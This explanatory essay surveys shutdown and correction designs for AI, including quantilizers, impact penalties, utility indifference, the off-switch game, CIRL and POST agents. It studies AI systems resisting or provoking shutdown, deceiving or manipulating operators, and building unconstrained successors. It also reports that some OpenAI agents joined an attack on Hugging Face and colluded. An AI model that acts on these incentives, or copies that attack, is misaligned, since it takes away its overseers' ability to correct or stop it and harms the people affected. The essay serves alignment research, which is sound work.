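Suppose one in a million ordinary plans is harmful and q is 0.01. Even if every harmful plan is also highly profitable, the quantilizer chooses one at most once in 10,000 tries. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The choice is probably safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten, whereas a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

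The bound is useless once the share of harmful plans among the ordinary ones reaches q, because it then allows the quantilizer to do harm every time. The design therefore depends on a safe enough set of ordinary plans, and *Embedded Agency* asks where such trusted distributions would come from. Human behaviour is one candidate. The behaviour of today's AI agents might be a poor one, since in July 2026 very roughly one in a hundred of the agents OpenAI launched joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the ordinary plans came from agents like those and q were 0.01, the bound would guarantee almost nothing.

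Repetition also weakens the bound, because small risks add up over thousands of runs, as they do with repeated questions to a boxed AI. Quantilizing each step of a plan separately is worse, because the factors multiply. With a factor of 100 per step, a harmful sequence of three steps could become a million times as likely, enough to raise a one-in-a-million chance to a certainty.

The same arithmetic limits how useful a quantilizer can be. If one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 finds such a plan at most once in 10,000 tries. A smaller q would help, but it would loosen the limit on harm by the same factor. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that weaker optimisation in general restricts all of an agent's planning and probably reduces performance too much.

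Making a system optimise less aggressively also doesn't remove its tendency to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers, among other decision rules. Most of a quantilizer's safety comes from drawing on ordinary plans, and drawing at random from a dangerous set of plans doesn't make the quantilizer safe.

### Charging for impact

An impact penalty leaves the agent free to search for the best plan but makes it pay for disturbing the world. In attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, the agent has its main task and a set of auxiliary goals that it never actually pursues. These goals serve as a gauge. Before each action, the agent works out how well it could do on each of them afterwards, and compares this with how well it could do if it took no action. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable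 Oversight* (2026) sets out the method, the agent maximises roughly

task reward − λ × (total change in attainable scores) / (total attainable scores after doing nothing)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gains count as much as losses, so acquiring power is as costly as destroying something.

Suppose there is one auxiliary goal, on which the agent could score 10 if it did nothing. A modest plan earns a task reward of 1 and lowers the attainable score to 9, a relative change of 0.1. A second plan takes over a neighbouring computer, earns a reward of 2 and raises the attainable score to 40, a relative change of 3. Each plan's value is its reward minus λ times the relative change. If λ is 1, the modest plan is worth 0.9 and the takeover is worth −1. If λ is 0.1, the modest plan is worth 0.99 and the takeover is worth 1.7, so the agent chooses the takeover.

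*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) reports that agents with this penalty behaved cautiously and effectively in small simulated worlds. The method assumes that an agent which keeps its options open for many arbitrary goals will usually also preserve people's ability to get what they really wanted, so no one has to write down what that was.

Most of the difficulty with an impact penalty is in defining impact. The choice of auxiliary goals determines which changes count as impact. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for an agent already driving a car. And a penalty weight λ that works in a small simulation could be too weak for an agent with more ambitious plans available.

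*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* addresses this last problem by adjusting λ while the system runs, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee is valuable for mistakes that people can notice and repair, but much less reassuring for a mistake that would end their control, since a low long-run rate still allows one to happen.

### Services, tools and agents

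In 2019, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether anyone needs a single general agent. In his services model, many systems each do a bounded task with limited time and resources, and together they can do whatever a general agent could, including developing new services. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe ways to keep such systems narrow. Developers can train a system on data from a single field, or distil it from a more general model, and restrict its actions to that field, such as operating a drug-discovery robot. They warn that narrow systems might still collude, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did.

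The services model does not prevent an intelligence explosion, and Drexler expected AI services to speed up AI research. In the feedback model, acceleration depends on the research done, regardless of the goals of the systems doing it. If r is above 1, a fully automated laboratory of services with limited aims accelerates just as a single agent with broad goals would. The hoped-for benefit is that no single system in the loop has plans for the outcome.

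Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues that systems like these will be outcompeted by agents. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to read the advice and act on it, so a company that lets its AI act will be faster. He adds that agents should reason better, because choosing which data to collect, which experiment to run and which calculation to spend time on is a way of acting, and systems that learn to choose well learn more.

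AI research has so far developed as Gwern predicted. Companies have moved from chatbots that could advise their engineers to agents that write the code and run the experiments. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition favors more autonomous systems, and they think only global coordination can stop this. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits if a safer kind of AI can provide most of the benefits.

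### A predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, which would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. They think dangerous agency needs intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence, but no goals and very little means to act. One part proposes theories that explain the data, and another averages over these theories to answer questions. It could also pick useful experiments by estimating how much each would reduce uncertainty between theories, which partly answers Gwern's objection. However, researchers have tried the underlying methods only on theories in narrow fields, using networks much smaller than leading models.

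The design tries to stop goals from forming during training, whereas most of the oracle proposals discussed earlier contain a system that may already have them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two measures for doing this. First, human text enters the training data as a record of who said what, so the system learns to explain people's claims and drives without adopting them. Second, training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A separate guardrail uses the predictor's estimates to withhold any answer that would raise the probability of a specified harm by too much, compared with giving no answer.

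The safety case includes a bound:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how far they are from the ideal one, as measured by the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the risk would be no more than one in a million.

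This has the same form as the quantilizer bound, in which a rare event stays rare when its probability is multiplied by a limited factor. It also has the same weakness, since the proof is a few lines of algebra and the conclusion depends on the values of R and C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is modest because nothing in training encourages those errors. They give no measurements of either value, and the numbers above are only an illustration.

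LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that its argument also leaves out deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and agents built on top of the predictor. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most-cited computer scientists, launched LawZero as a nonprofit in June 2025 to develop the idea.

A user could easily build an agent on top of Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what an agent with some goal would do next, carrying out each answer and reporting the result. The proposed remedy is to have another copy of Scientist AI screen the questions and answers. *AI Safety* (2026) argues that even a trustworthy predictor needs independent verification and operational controls.

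Nobody appears to have built a full Scientist AI yet. The 2026 paper specifies what the training-data labelling step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed papers but no completed system.

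One of those papers does report experiments on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The models could detect and locate disturbances researchers had made to their internal activity, often perfectly. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to tell when it is in training. The experiments tested for a possible danger and give no evidence on whether Scientist AI would work.

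### What a limited system might build

A limit on a system's aims does not automatically apply to other systems it builds. If a company asks a satisficer for a model that scores 90% on a test, the simplest plan might be to train a successor that pursues higher scores without limit. The satisficer's target does not restrict what the successor does afterwards. One reader of Armstrong's post thought this more worrying than a satisficer that rewrites itself, because a helper built to gather resources could keep gathering them after the satisficer had met its target.

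A quantilizer avoids this only if ordinary plans rarely involve building such a successor. That may be true of plans for trading shares, but AI laboratories ordinarily plan to build more capable models. The bound also weakens if each generation learns what is ordinary from the previous generation's choices. With a q of 0.01, a one-in-a-million risk could rise to one in 10,000 in the first generation, one in 100 in the second and certainty in the third.

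Impact penalties address this more directly, because they can count a successor as impact. If an agent builds a powerful assistant that follows its orders, it could achieve far more on its auxiliary goals, so attainable utility preservation penalizes it heavily. But if the successor has its own aims and ignores the agent, the agent's ability to achieve those goals may barely change, and the penalty could be small however powerful the successor is. Designers could try to fix this by measuring what the agent and everything it has built could achieve together. They would then need a rule for what counts as built by the agent, which is awkward when thousands of agents contribute to one model.

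Even a perfect rule would suit some jobs better than others. It makes sense to forbid a drug-design system from building other AI systems, but building them is an automated AI researcher's job. A penalty large enough to prevent a dangerous successor might prevent any successor. The company would have to exempt the successor it asked for, and the penalty would then do little to limit that successor's aims.

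Limiting how far ahead a system plans addresses part of the problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes myopic training, in which outcomes beyond a short period do not affect what the system learns, and an overseer's approval stands in for long-term results. Researchers have found in experiments that this can prevent language-model agents from learning to cheat over several steps, for instance when they write tests and then code. A system trained this way should have little incentive to plant something in a successor for a benefit months later. But it also gains nothing from making the successor equally short-sighted, unless the overseer asks for that and can tell whether it has been done.

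Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI as an adviser on whether a safe superintelligence can be built, and if so how. They prefer it to an agent for this because an agent with hidden goals might propose code with a back door that people could not detect. Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail, but it would have to be at least as capable as the agent it guards. Developers would therefore have to hold back each more capable agent until they had a Scientist AI to match it, and a developer that didn't wait would have the stronger agent first.

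## Corrigibility by changing what shutdown is worth

A system with limited aims may still have the wrong ones, which gives it a reason to stop its operators from correcting them. One way to remove that reason is to change what the system expects to gain or lose from being switched off.

### The 2015 requirements

The standard statement of the problem comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper by three MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong. They call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and they require at least the following:

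- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. It may therefore create only agents that are also corrigible.

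They then narrow the problem to an agent with a shutdown button and ask what its utility function would have to do. It must give the agent a reason to shut down when somebody presses the button, but no reason to prevent the press, press the button itself or get somebody else to press it. It should give the agent a reason to build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal. The button was a small test case for correction in general, and nobody expected to fit real systems with one.

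Later papers paraphrase these two lists and number them differently. Nayebi (2026) labels the five requirements for the utility function from S1 onwards, while Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) uses S1 to S4 for the four parts of the definition.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that never has an incentive to deceive people or block the shutdown button. They object to the obvious approach of penalising those behaviours, because the agent would still gain from misleading its programmers and so would search for methods that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

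### Compensation for shutdown

Suppose an agent expects 100 units of utility from continuing and 5 from shutting down. If it knows that someone is about to press the shutdown button, it would give up as much as 95 units to stop them. To remove this incentive, its designers would have to raise the value of shutdown to 100, but if they raise it any higher, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button.

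Armstrong's technique, utility indifference, sets that value by compensating the agent for exactly what it expects to lose. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility is

U_N if nobody presses the button

U_S + f if somebody does

where f = E(U_N | no press) − E(U_S | press)

U_N scores how well the agent does its normal job, U_S scores how well it shuts down, and E is the expected value given the agent's action. In the example, the compensation f is 100 − 5 = 95. If p is the probability of a press, the agent expects

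(1 − p) × 100 + p × (5 + 95) = 100

so p makes no difference to it. Now suppose that blocking the button would cost 1 unit of effort. Continuing would then be worth 99, the compensation would fall to 94, and the agent would expect 99 whether or not anyone tried to press the button. It does better to leave the button alone.

The agent also obeys once somebody has pressed the button. Its actions can no longer change the compensation, so shutting down gives it 5 + 95, while carrying on gives it only 0 + 95 if U_S scores carrying on at 0.

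The compensation has to change as the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins a lottery that makes continuing worth 1,000 while the compensation stays at 95, the agent again has a strong reason to block the button. If a setback reduces the value of continuing to 20, shutdown becomes the better outcome, and the agent would try to cause it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces MIRI's later account of this work, also makes the point that balancing the two outcomes once is not enough. In a realistic setting, f therefore needs a new value after every action and observation.

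### What an indifferent agent neglects

Soares and colleagues found that this agent has no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working. In their example, the agent starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose that making the machines stop safely on command would lower the project's value from 100 to 99. If the agent includes the safe stop, it gets 99 whether it continues or is shut down, because the compensation makes the two equal. If it leaves the safe stop out, continuing is worth 100. Shutdown might then be worth −1,000, because the machines would keep running, but the compensation rises to 1,100 and brings the total back to 100. The agent therefore leaves the safe stop out, however much damage the machines could do. For the same reason, it would not use any resources to repair a broken button or to make a successor obey one.

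This is hard to fix because two of the requirements conflict. An agent that behaves exactly like an ordinary maximiser until somebody presses the button cannot also accept a worse result to keep the button working. Designers would have to decide how much worse a result it should accept. Telling it to put preserving the button above everything else would not work, because it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

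The second flaw is that the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected value is 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The compensation makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm because it expects 10 instead of 5.

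An agent that could not reach its own shutdown button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever its plans went badly, so that people would press the button. If it expected people to shut it down after what it considered very good news, it would have a reason to change those people. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of calculating the expected values might fix the second flaw, but they were less hopeful about the first.

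They also had no definition of a safe shutdown. If an agent is halfway through putting up a building, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building first would keep parts of the agent running for days.

Mathematicians at MIRI's workshops on the problem, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, failed to find a good solution. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* treats this as a sign that correction conflicts with how capable planners work. It concedes that the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory, so the failure of a few workshops is fairly weak evidence. Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) states the difficulty more generally in three theorems, which have led to designs that change the structure of an agent's preferences.

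### The off-switch game

An indifferent agent learns nothing useful when people press the shutdown button, because its compensation is the same whatever their reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed an agent that values the off switch as a source of information. The robot tries to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what she wants, so if she reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the robot was about to do something bad for her.

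The robot can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to approve it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person never makes a mistake, she allows the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

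Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The result depends on the person's choice carrying information about the action. If lightning hit the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to disconnect the switch and act.

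Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. In general, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot thinks the action is probably good, deferring is better only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. The table shows how this limit changes as the robot becomes more confident.

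| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Deferring pays if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

A robot that is 60% or 90% sure would defer to an operator who is wrong one time in twenty. Once the robot has learned enough to be 99% sure, it would no longer defer, even though the operator is as reliable as before.

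This is a serious weakness in a system that learns faster than its operators. As the system learns, its chance of error falls, while theirs stays the same or rises because its proposals become harder to judge. Its incentive to defer therefore shrinks, and a successor that inherits what it has learned would start with even less incentive.

At 99% confidence, even a perfect operator adds only 0.1 to the expected value, so deferring is a mistake if the delay reduces it by more than that. An automated laboratory that had to stop for a day while someone read a proposal could easily lose more than 0.1.

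Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a more realistic person, who is more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. They assume that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to defer is then

σ² × s − |μ| × c

where s is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her judgement, and the second is what it would cost to have her overrule the robot at random. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks and so does the benefit. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

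### Whether the system should always defer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think a robot should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a later result by Milli and colleagues that when people are not perfectly rational, a system can serve them better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their literal instructions.

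This is a good argument if the system's confidence is justified. But operators most need an off switch when they suspect it isn't, and a system that is 99% sure ignores them just as readily when its confidence is misplaced.

Designers could try to preserve deference by keeping the system more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the system less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Keeping a very capable system correctable this way would therefore make it much less useful.

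High stakes provide a better defence, because a system that takes rare disasters seriously has a reason to consult even quite fallible people about them. Suppose the system is 99% sure that an action is worth +10, but the bad outcome is −500 instead of −10. Acting at once is now worth 4.9, and deferring is worth 9.9 − 14.9e, where e is the probability that the operator is wrong. Deferring is therefore better as long as the operator is wrong less than about a third of the time.

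Thorstad goes further and argues that an urgent request to shut down is credible evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, especially if people can say how worried they are. A system that updates on the request might then prefer to be off. He compares such a system to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. He thinks a system would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe only if it were badly confused about what people want or largely unconcerned with it, and that anyone who expects such a system needs to explain why.

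### When the system's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming mistake could produce that confusion. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to learn and satisfy a person's preferences. In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so that the system values the risky action at 2 or 54.

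The faulty system is still uncertain about the person's preferences, but the uncertainty no longer makes it cautious because the risky action looks better than the safe one in both cases. Nothing the person says can change its choice, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. The harmful combination occurs 5% of the time and causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. That is more than the person can gain in all the other cases, so she would do better not to use the system.

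If the programmers instead hard-code the system to obey the shutdown instruction, she can get an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if the faulty system finds a way to avoid the point where she can give the instruction. Compensating the system for shutdown does not reliably prevent this. In a simple version that Carey tests, the system accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the button if it can gain slightly, for instance by reusing the button's hardware.

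A system can also be uncertain about the wrong question. Soares and colleagues describe one whose programmers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might try to learn whether people get more satisfaction from opiates or stimulants, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* adds that a system could work out what it would eventually conclude about its values, adopt that conclusion at once, and ignore people who said the learning process had gone wrong.

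The natural reply is to make the system uncertain about its own design as well. Carey agrees that this would work if the uncertainty covered everything that could matter, but reasoning about every possible world and every possible set of values takes far too much computing power. Programmers would have to use approximations, which might also contain mistakes.

Carey proposes relying on a shutdown module that is simple enough for people to verify and could override the rest of the system, even if the rest contained large errors. The system would have to have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it. He thinks such a system could probably fit within the CIRL framework, but he does not design one. The module would be much easier to check than a complete model of human values, but designers would still have to give a capable system an incentive to leave it alone, which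 is the original problem.

### Private information

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the system knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a system might bypass even a perfectly rational person whose interests it shares.

In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each.

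| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The user then cannot stop the assistant from running legacy code on version 2.0, where that code does slight harm.

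The system can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows, but it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which deference falls as people become better informed. In a variant of the example, a user who learns her full version number instead of just its first digit gets a better result on average, but the assistant asks her less often. Letting the assistant send her one more message can also change it from always asking to hardly ever asking.

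Since these policies give the person the highest average payoff, she might have no reason to object. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff in a model may leave out some of what she cares about, perhaps including her ability to intervene. They also show that a system can always defer if it can tell the person everything it has observed. That is possible when it has only observed a type of code, but an automated researcher that has run thousands of experiments would struggle to do the same for someone who had to decide within hours. Their model covers a single decision, and they do not know how often their stranger cases would arise in practice.

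### Whether learning always pays

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't make an ideal decision-maker worse off on average. The argument for deferring to the human in the off-switch game is very similar. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines the assumptions behind that argument.

Good's theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, because the evidence might mislead it. Conditionalization is so demanding that real systems could at best approximate it. A system that knew this would give some probability to updating wrongly, and in some situation it would then do best to refuse free information.

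This result is weaker than it may sound, because people may not want to shut the system down in that situation. Neth also reports in the footnotes a referee's suggestion that designers could avoid decision rules that make systems averse to information. Neth considers this reasonable, but replies that many people are sensitive to risk and might want their machines to be too.

His other, more practical objection is that even a system that values learning may misunderstand what people tell it. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always knows what she wants and the assistant always hears her correctly, asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant mistakes her yes for a no, or the reverse, one time in 80, asking becomes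 slightly worse than booking at once.

Defenders can include such human and technical failings in the game, as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) does for people with limited rationality. This makes the model more realistic, but the system still has less reason to defer when people are less reliable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) accepts this point and argues that safety needs more than uncertainty.

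### Learning despite interruptions

Training can also make a system harder to stop. Suppose people halt a warehouse robot whenever it goes near a staircase, and each time it loses the reward for the delivery it was making. The robot may learn to avoid the staircase, which might be welcome, or to avoid the people who halt it.

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong looked for learning algorithms without this problem. They treated an interruption as a temporary, forced change in the agent's behaviour. Off-policy algorithms can estimate the value of the best behaviour even while the agent is doing something else. If there are limits on how often people interrupt, some of these algorithms eventually learn the behaviour they would have learned without interruptions.

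Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this result complementary to theirs, because it shows when interruptions leave learning undisturbed, while the off-switch game shows when an agent behaving optimally would allow them. Being stopped would not teach an agent trained this way to resist, but the agent could still work out that an off switch threatened its plans. *The Veto Variable* points out that the guarantee holds only for particular algorithms and only in the long run. If a self-improving system gave its successor a new learning algorithm, people would need a new proof, and they might have to interrupt the successor long before the guarantee offered much assurance.

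### Agents that want to be shut down

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest making shutdown the system's only final goal. People would get it to do useful work by agreeing to switch it off once it had finished a task. The appeal is that a system that escaped its operators' control would have a reason to switch itself off and no reason to gather power for later.

The main worry is that a system that cannot reach its own shutdown button might do something harmful to make people press it. If its task would take a month, frightening its operators might get it switched off the same afternoon. Soares and colleagues had the same worry about setting the value of shutdown too high.

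The operators would have closed off the easy ways for the system to switch itself off, because otherwise it would never do any work. This weakens the possible reply that a system able to do serious damage could probably find an easier way to shut down. In one of Carey's examples, a large reward for shutdown makes a properly working system shut down as readily as a faulty one, so its owner gets nothing from either.

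Thorstad does not think designers should forbid a system from causing its own shutdown, because people might want it to encourage them to shut it down before a catastrophe. That is a good reason to let it warn them, but a system whose only goal is shutdown would have the same incentive to give a false warning as a true one. If its goal was to stay off permanently, it might also try to prevent anyone from switching it on again.

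## Corrigibility by changing the structure of preferences

Utility indifference, the off-switch game and a goal of being shut down all give shutdown a value, which the agent compares with the value of carrying on. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher now at MIT, proved three theorems in *The shutdown problem* about the trouble this comparison causes. They apply to any agent whose preferences meet a few ordinary conditions, whatever its goal. He then proposed an agent that does not make the comparison.

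### Three theorems about the button

Thornley's agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. His first theorem covers situations in which the agent gives up nothing by interfering and changes only the chance that the button is pressed. In those situations, an agent that would rather keep running will try to prevent the press, and one that would rather shut down will try to cause it.

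The proof assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and does not object to interfering with the button in itself. Its preferences must also be transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). They must not depend on what other options are available, or change when probability moves between outcomes the agent values equally.

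This theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem shows that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. The second theorem keeps transitivity and independence from other options and adds completeness, which means that given any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. For example, suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts before an early or a late shutdown, which gives 36 pairs of one early-shutdown outcome and one late-shutdown outcome. If the agent values three facts and an early shutdown exactly as much as two facts and a late one, it must prefer three facts and a late shutdown to both. Each early outcome can therefore tie with at most one late outcome, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. An agent that cared less about the number of facts would have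 fewer such preferences, but it would also be worse at its job.

The third theorem covers cases where the agent must give something up to interfere with the shutdown button. It again assumes completeness, transitivity and independence from other options, and requires the agent to value two histories equally if they achieve the same at every step and end in shutdown at the same time. Suppose the agent is patient enough to give up finding 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step, and does not mind whether shutdown follows its 50 facts immediately or after one idle step. Then it would also give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and find 101 instead. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent or cause a press of the button, and an agent with no patience could do little useful work.

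Designers could train the agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could tell whether the dislike was general enough and strong enough. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn only not to block it, and still mislead people about whether they need to press it. It might also behave well throughout training and later find an opportunity valuable enough to outweigh the dislike.

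To be sure that an agent won't interfere, designers have to make it violate at least one of the conditions. Utility indifference violates independence from other options. Thornley chose to give up completeness.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Someone who values two £10 notes equally will take whichever comes with an extra penny. Someone who can't decide whether to become a lawyer or a musician will probably still be undecided if the lawyer's salary rises by £1. Decision theorists say that the second person has a preferential gap, and that preferences with such gaps are incomplete.

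*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have no preference between any two runs of different lengths, where a run is everything that happens until shutdown. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". The agent can have almost any preferences between runs of equal length, so it can still care about doing its job well.

In his example, a misaligned agent cares only about making paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. It will run for either one step or two. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but is much more likely to run for two steps.

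| | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent compares the options separately for each length of run, and allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at both lengths. The only advantage of resisting is a greater chance of a longer run, which the agent does not value.

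This step assumes that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley compares the agent to a customer at an ice cream shop that picks flavours by spinning a wheel. If she has no preference among the flavours, she won't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the wheel. He expects ordinary training to teach competent agents to behave the same way, since such bribes waste the user's money. The resulting property, which he calls neutrality, is that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between run lengths.

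Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between lengths need not choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown, because a competent agent never treats any length as completely impossible, whatever it does. Both options in the table could lead to either length, so the agent can compare them length by length.

Neutrality does not settle every choice, because one option may be better for short runs and another for long ones. With some further assumptions, Thornley derives a rule that does. The agent chooses the option with the highest total

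u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

where u₁ is the expected utility if the run lasts one step, u₂ if it lasts two, and so on. The probabilities of the different lengths do not appear. Allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. The agent can still invest: giving up $1 at the first step to earn $3 at the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, while taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2. Designers can also give some lengths more weight than others. The agent behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do affects when they will die, but who still saves for old age.

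Resisting shutdown nearly always uses some time, energy or computing power, so a neutral agent should almost never do it. Thornley discusses two exceptions. An agent might happen to build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button. People can guard against this by having several ways to shut the agent down. An agent might also treat surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its power. If it would then expect to make ten paperclips, resisting scores 0 + 10, which is more than allowing shutdown scores.

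Thornley answers that surviving after barely trying would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would resist very little. In his example, this resistance raises the chance of a longer run only from 10% to 10.01%. But this is reassuring only if a weak attempt would fail, which becomes less certain as agents become more capable.

### Training neutral agents

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents in gridworlds. The agent moves around a small grid collecting coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The reward function, DReST, gives the agent less reward each time it repeats a run length it has already chosen. The agent therefore does best by varying the length at random and collecting as many coins as it can in the time available.

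They scored the agents on neutrality and usefulness. If p is the probability of each length, neutrality is

−Σ p log₂ p

With two possible run lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the chosen length. The agents learned to be useful and neutral.

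Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to agents in unfamiliar gridworlds and to language models. In these gridworlds, DReST agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with an ordinary reward, depending on the learning algorithm. The team also trained two small, freely downloadable language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them on a kind of choice absent from the training, in which a model could pay to influence when shutdown happened.

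| | Qwen, without DReST | Qwen, with DReST | Llama, without DReST | Llama, with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

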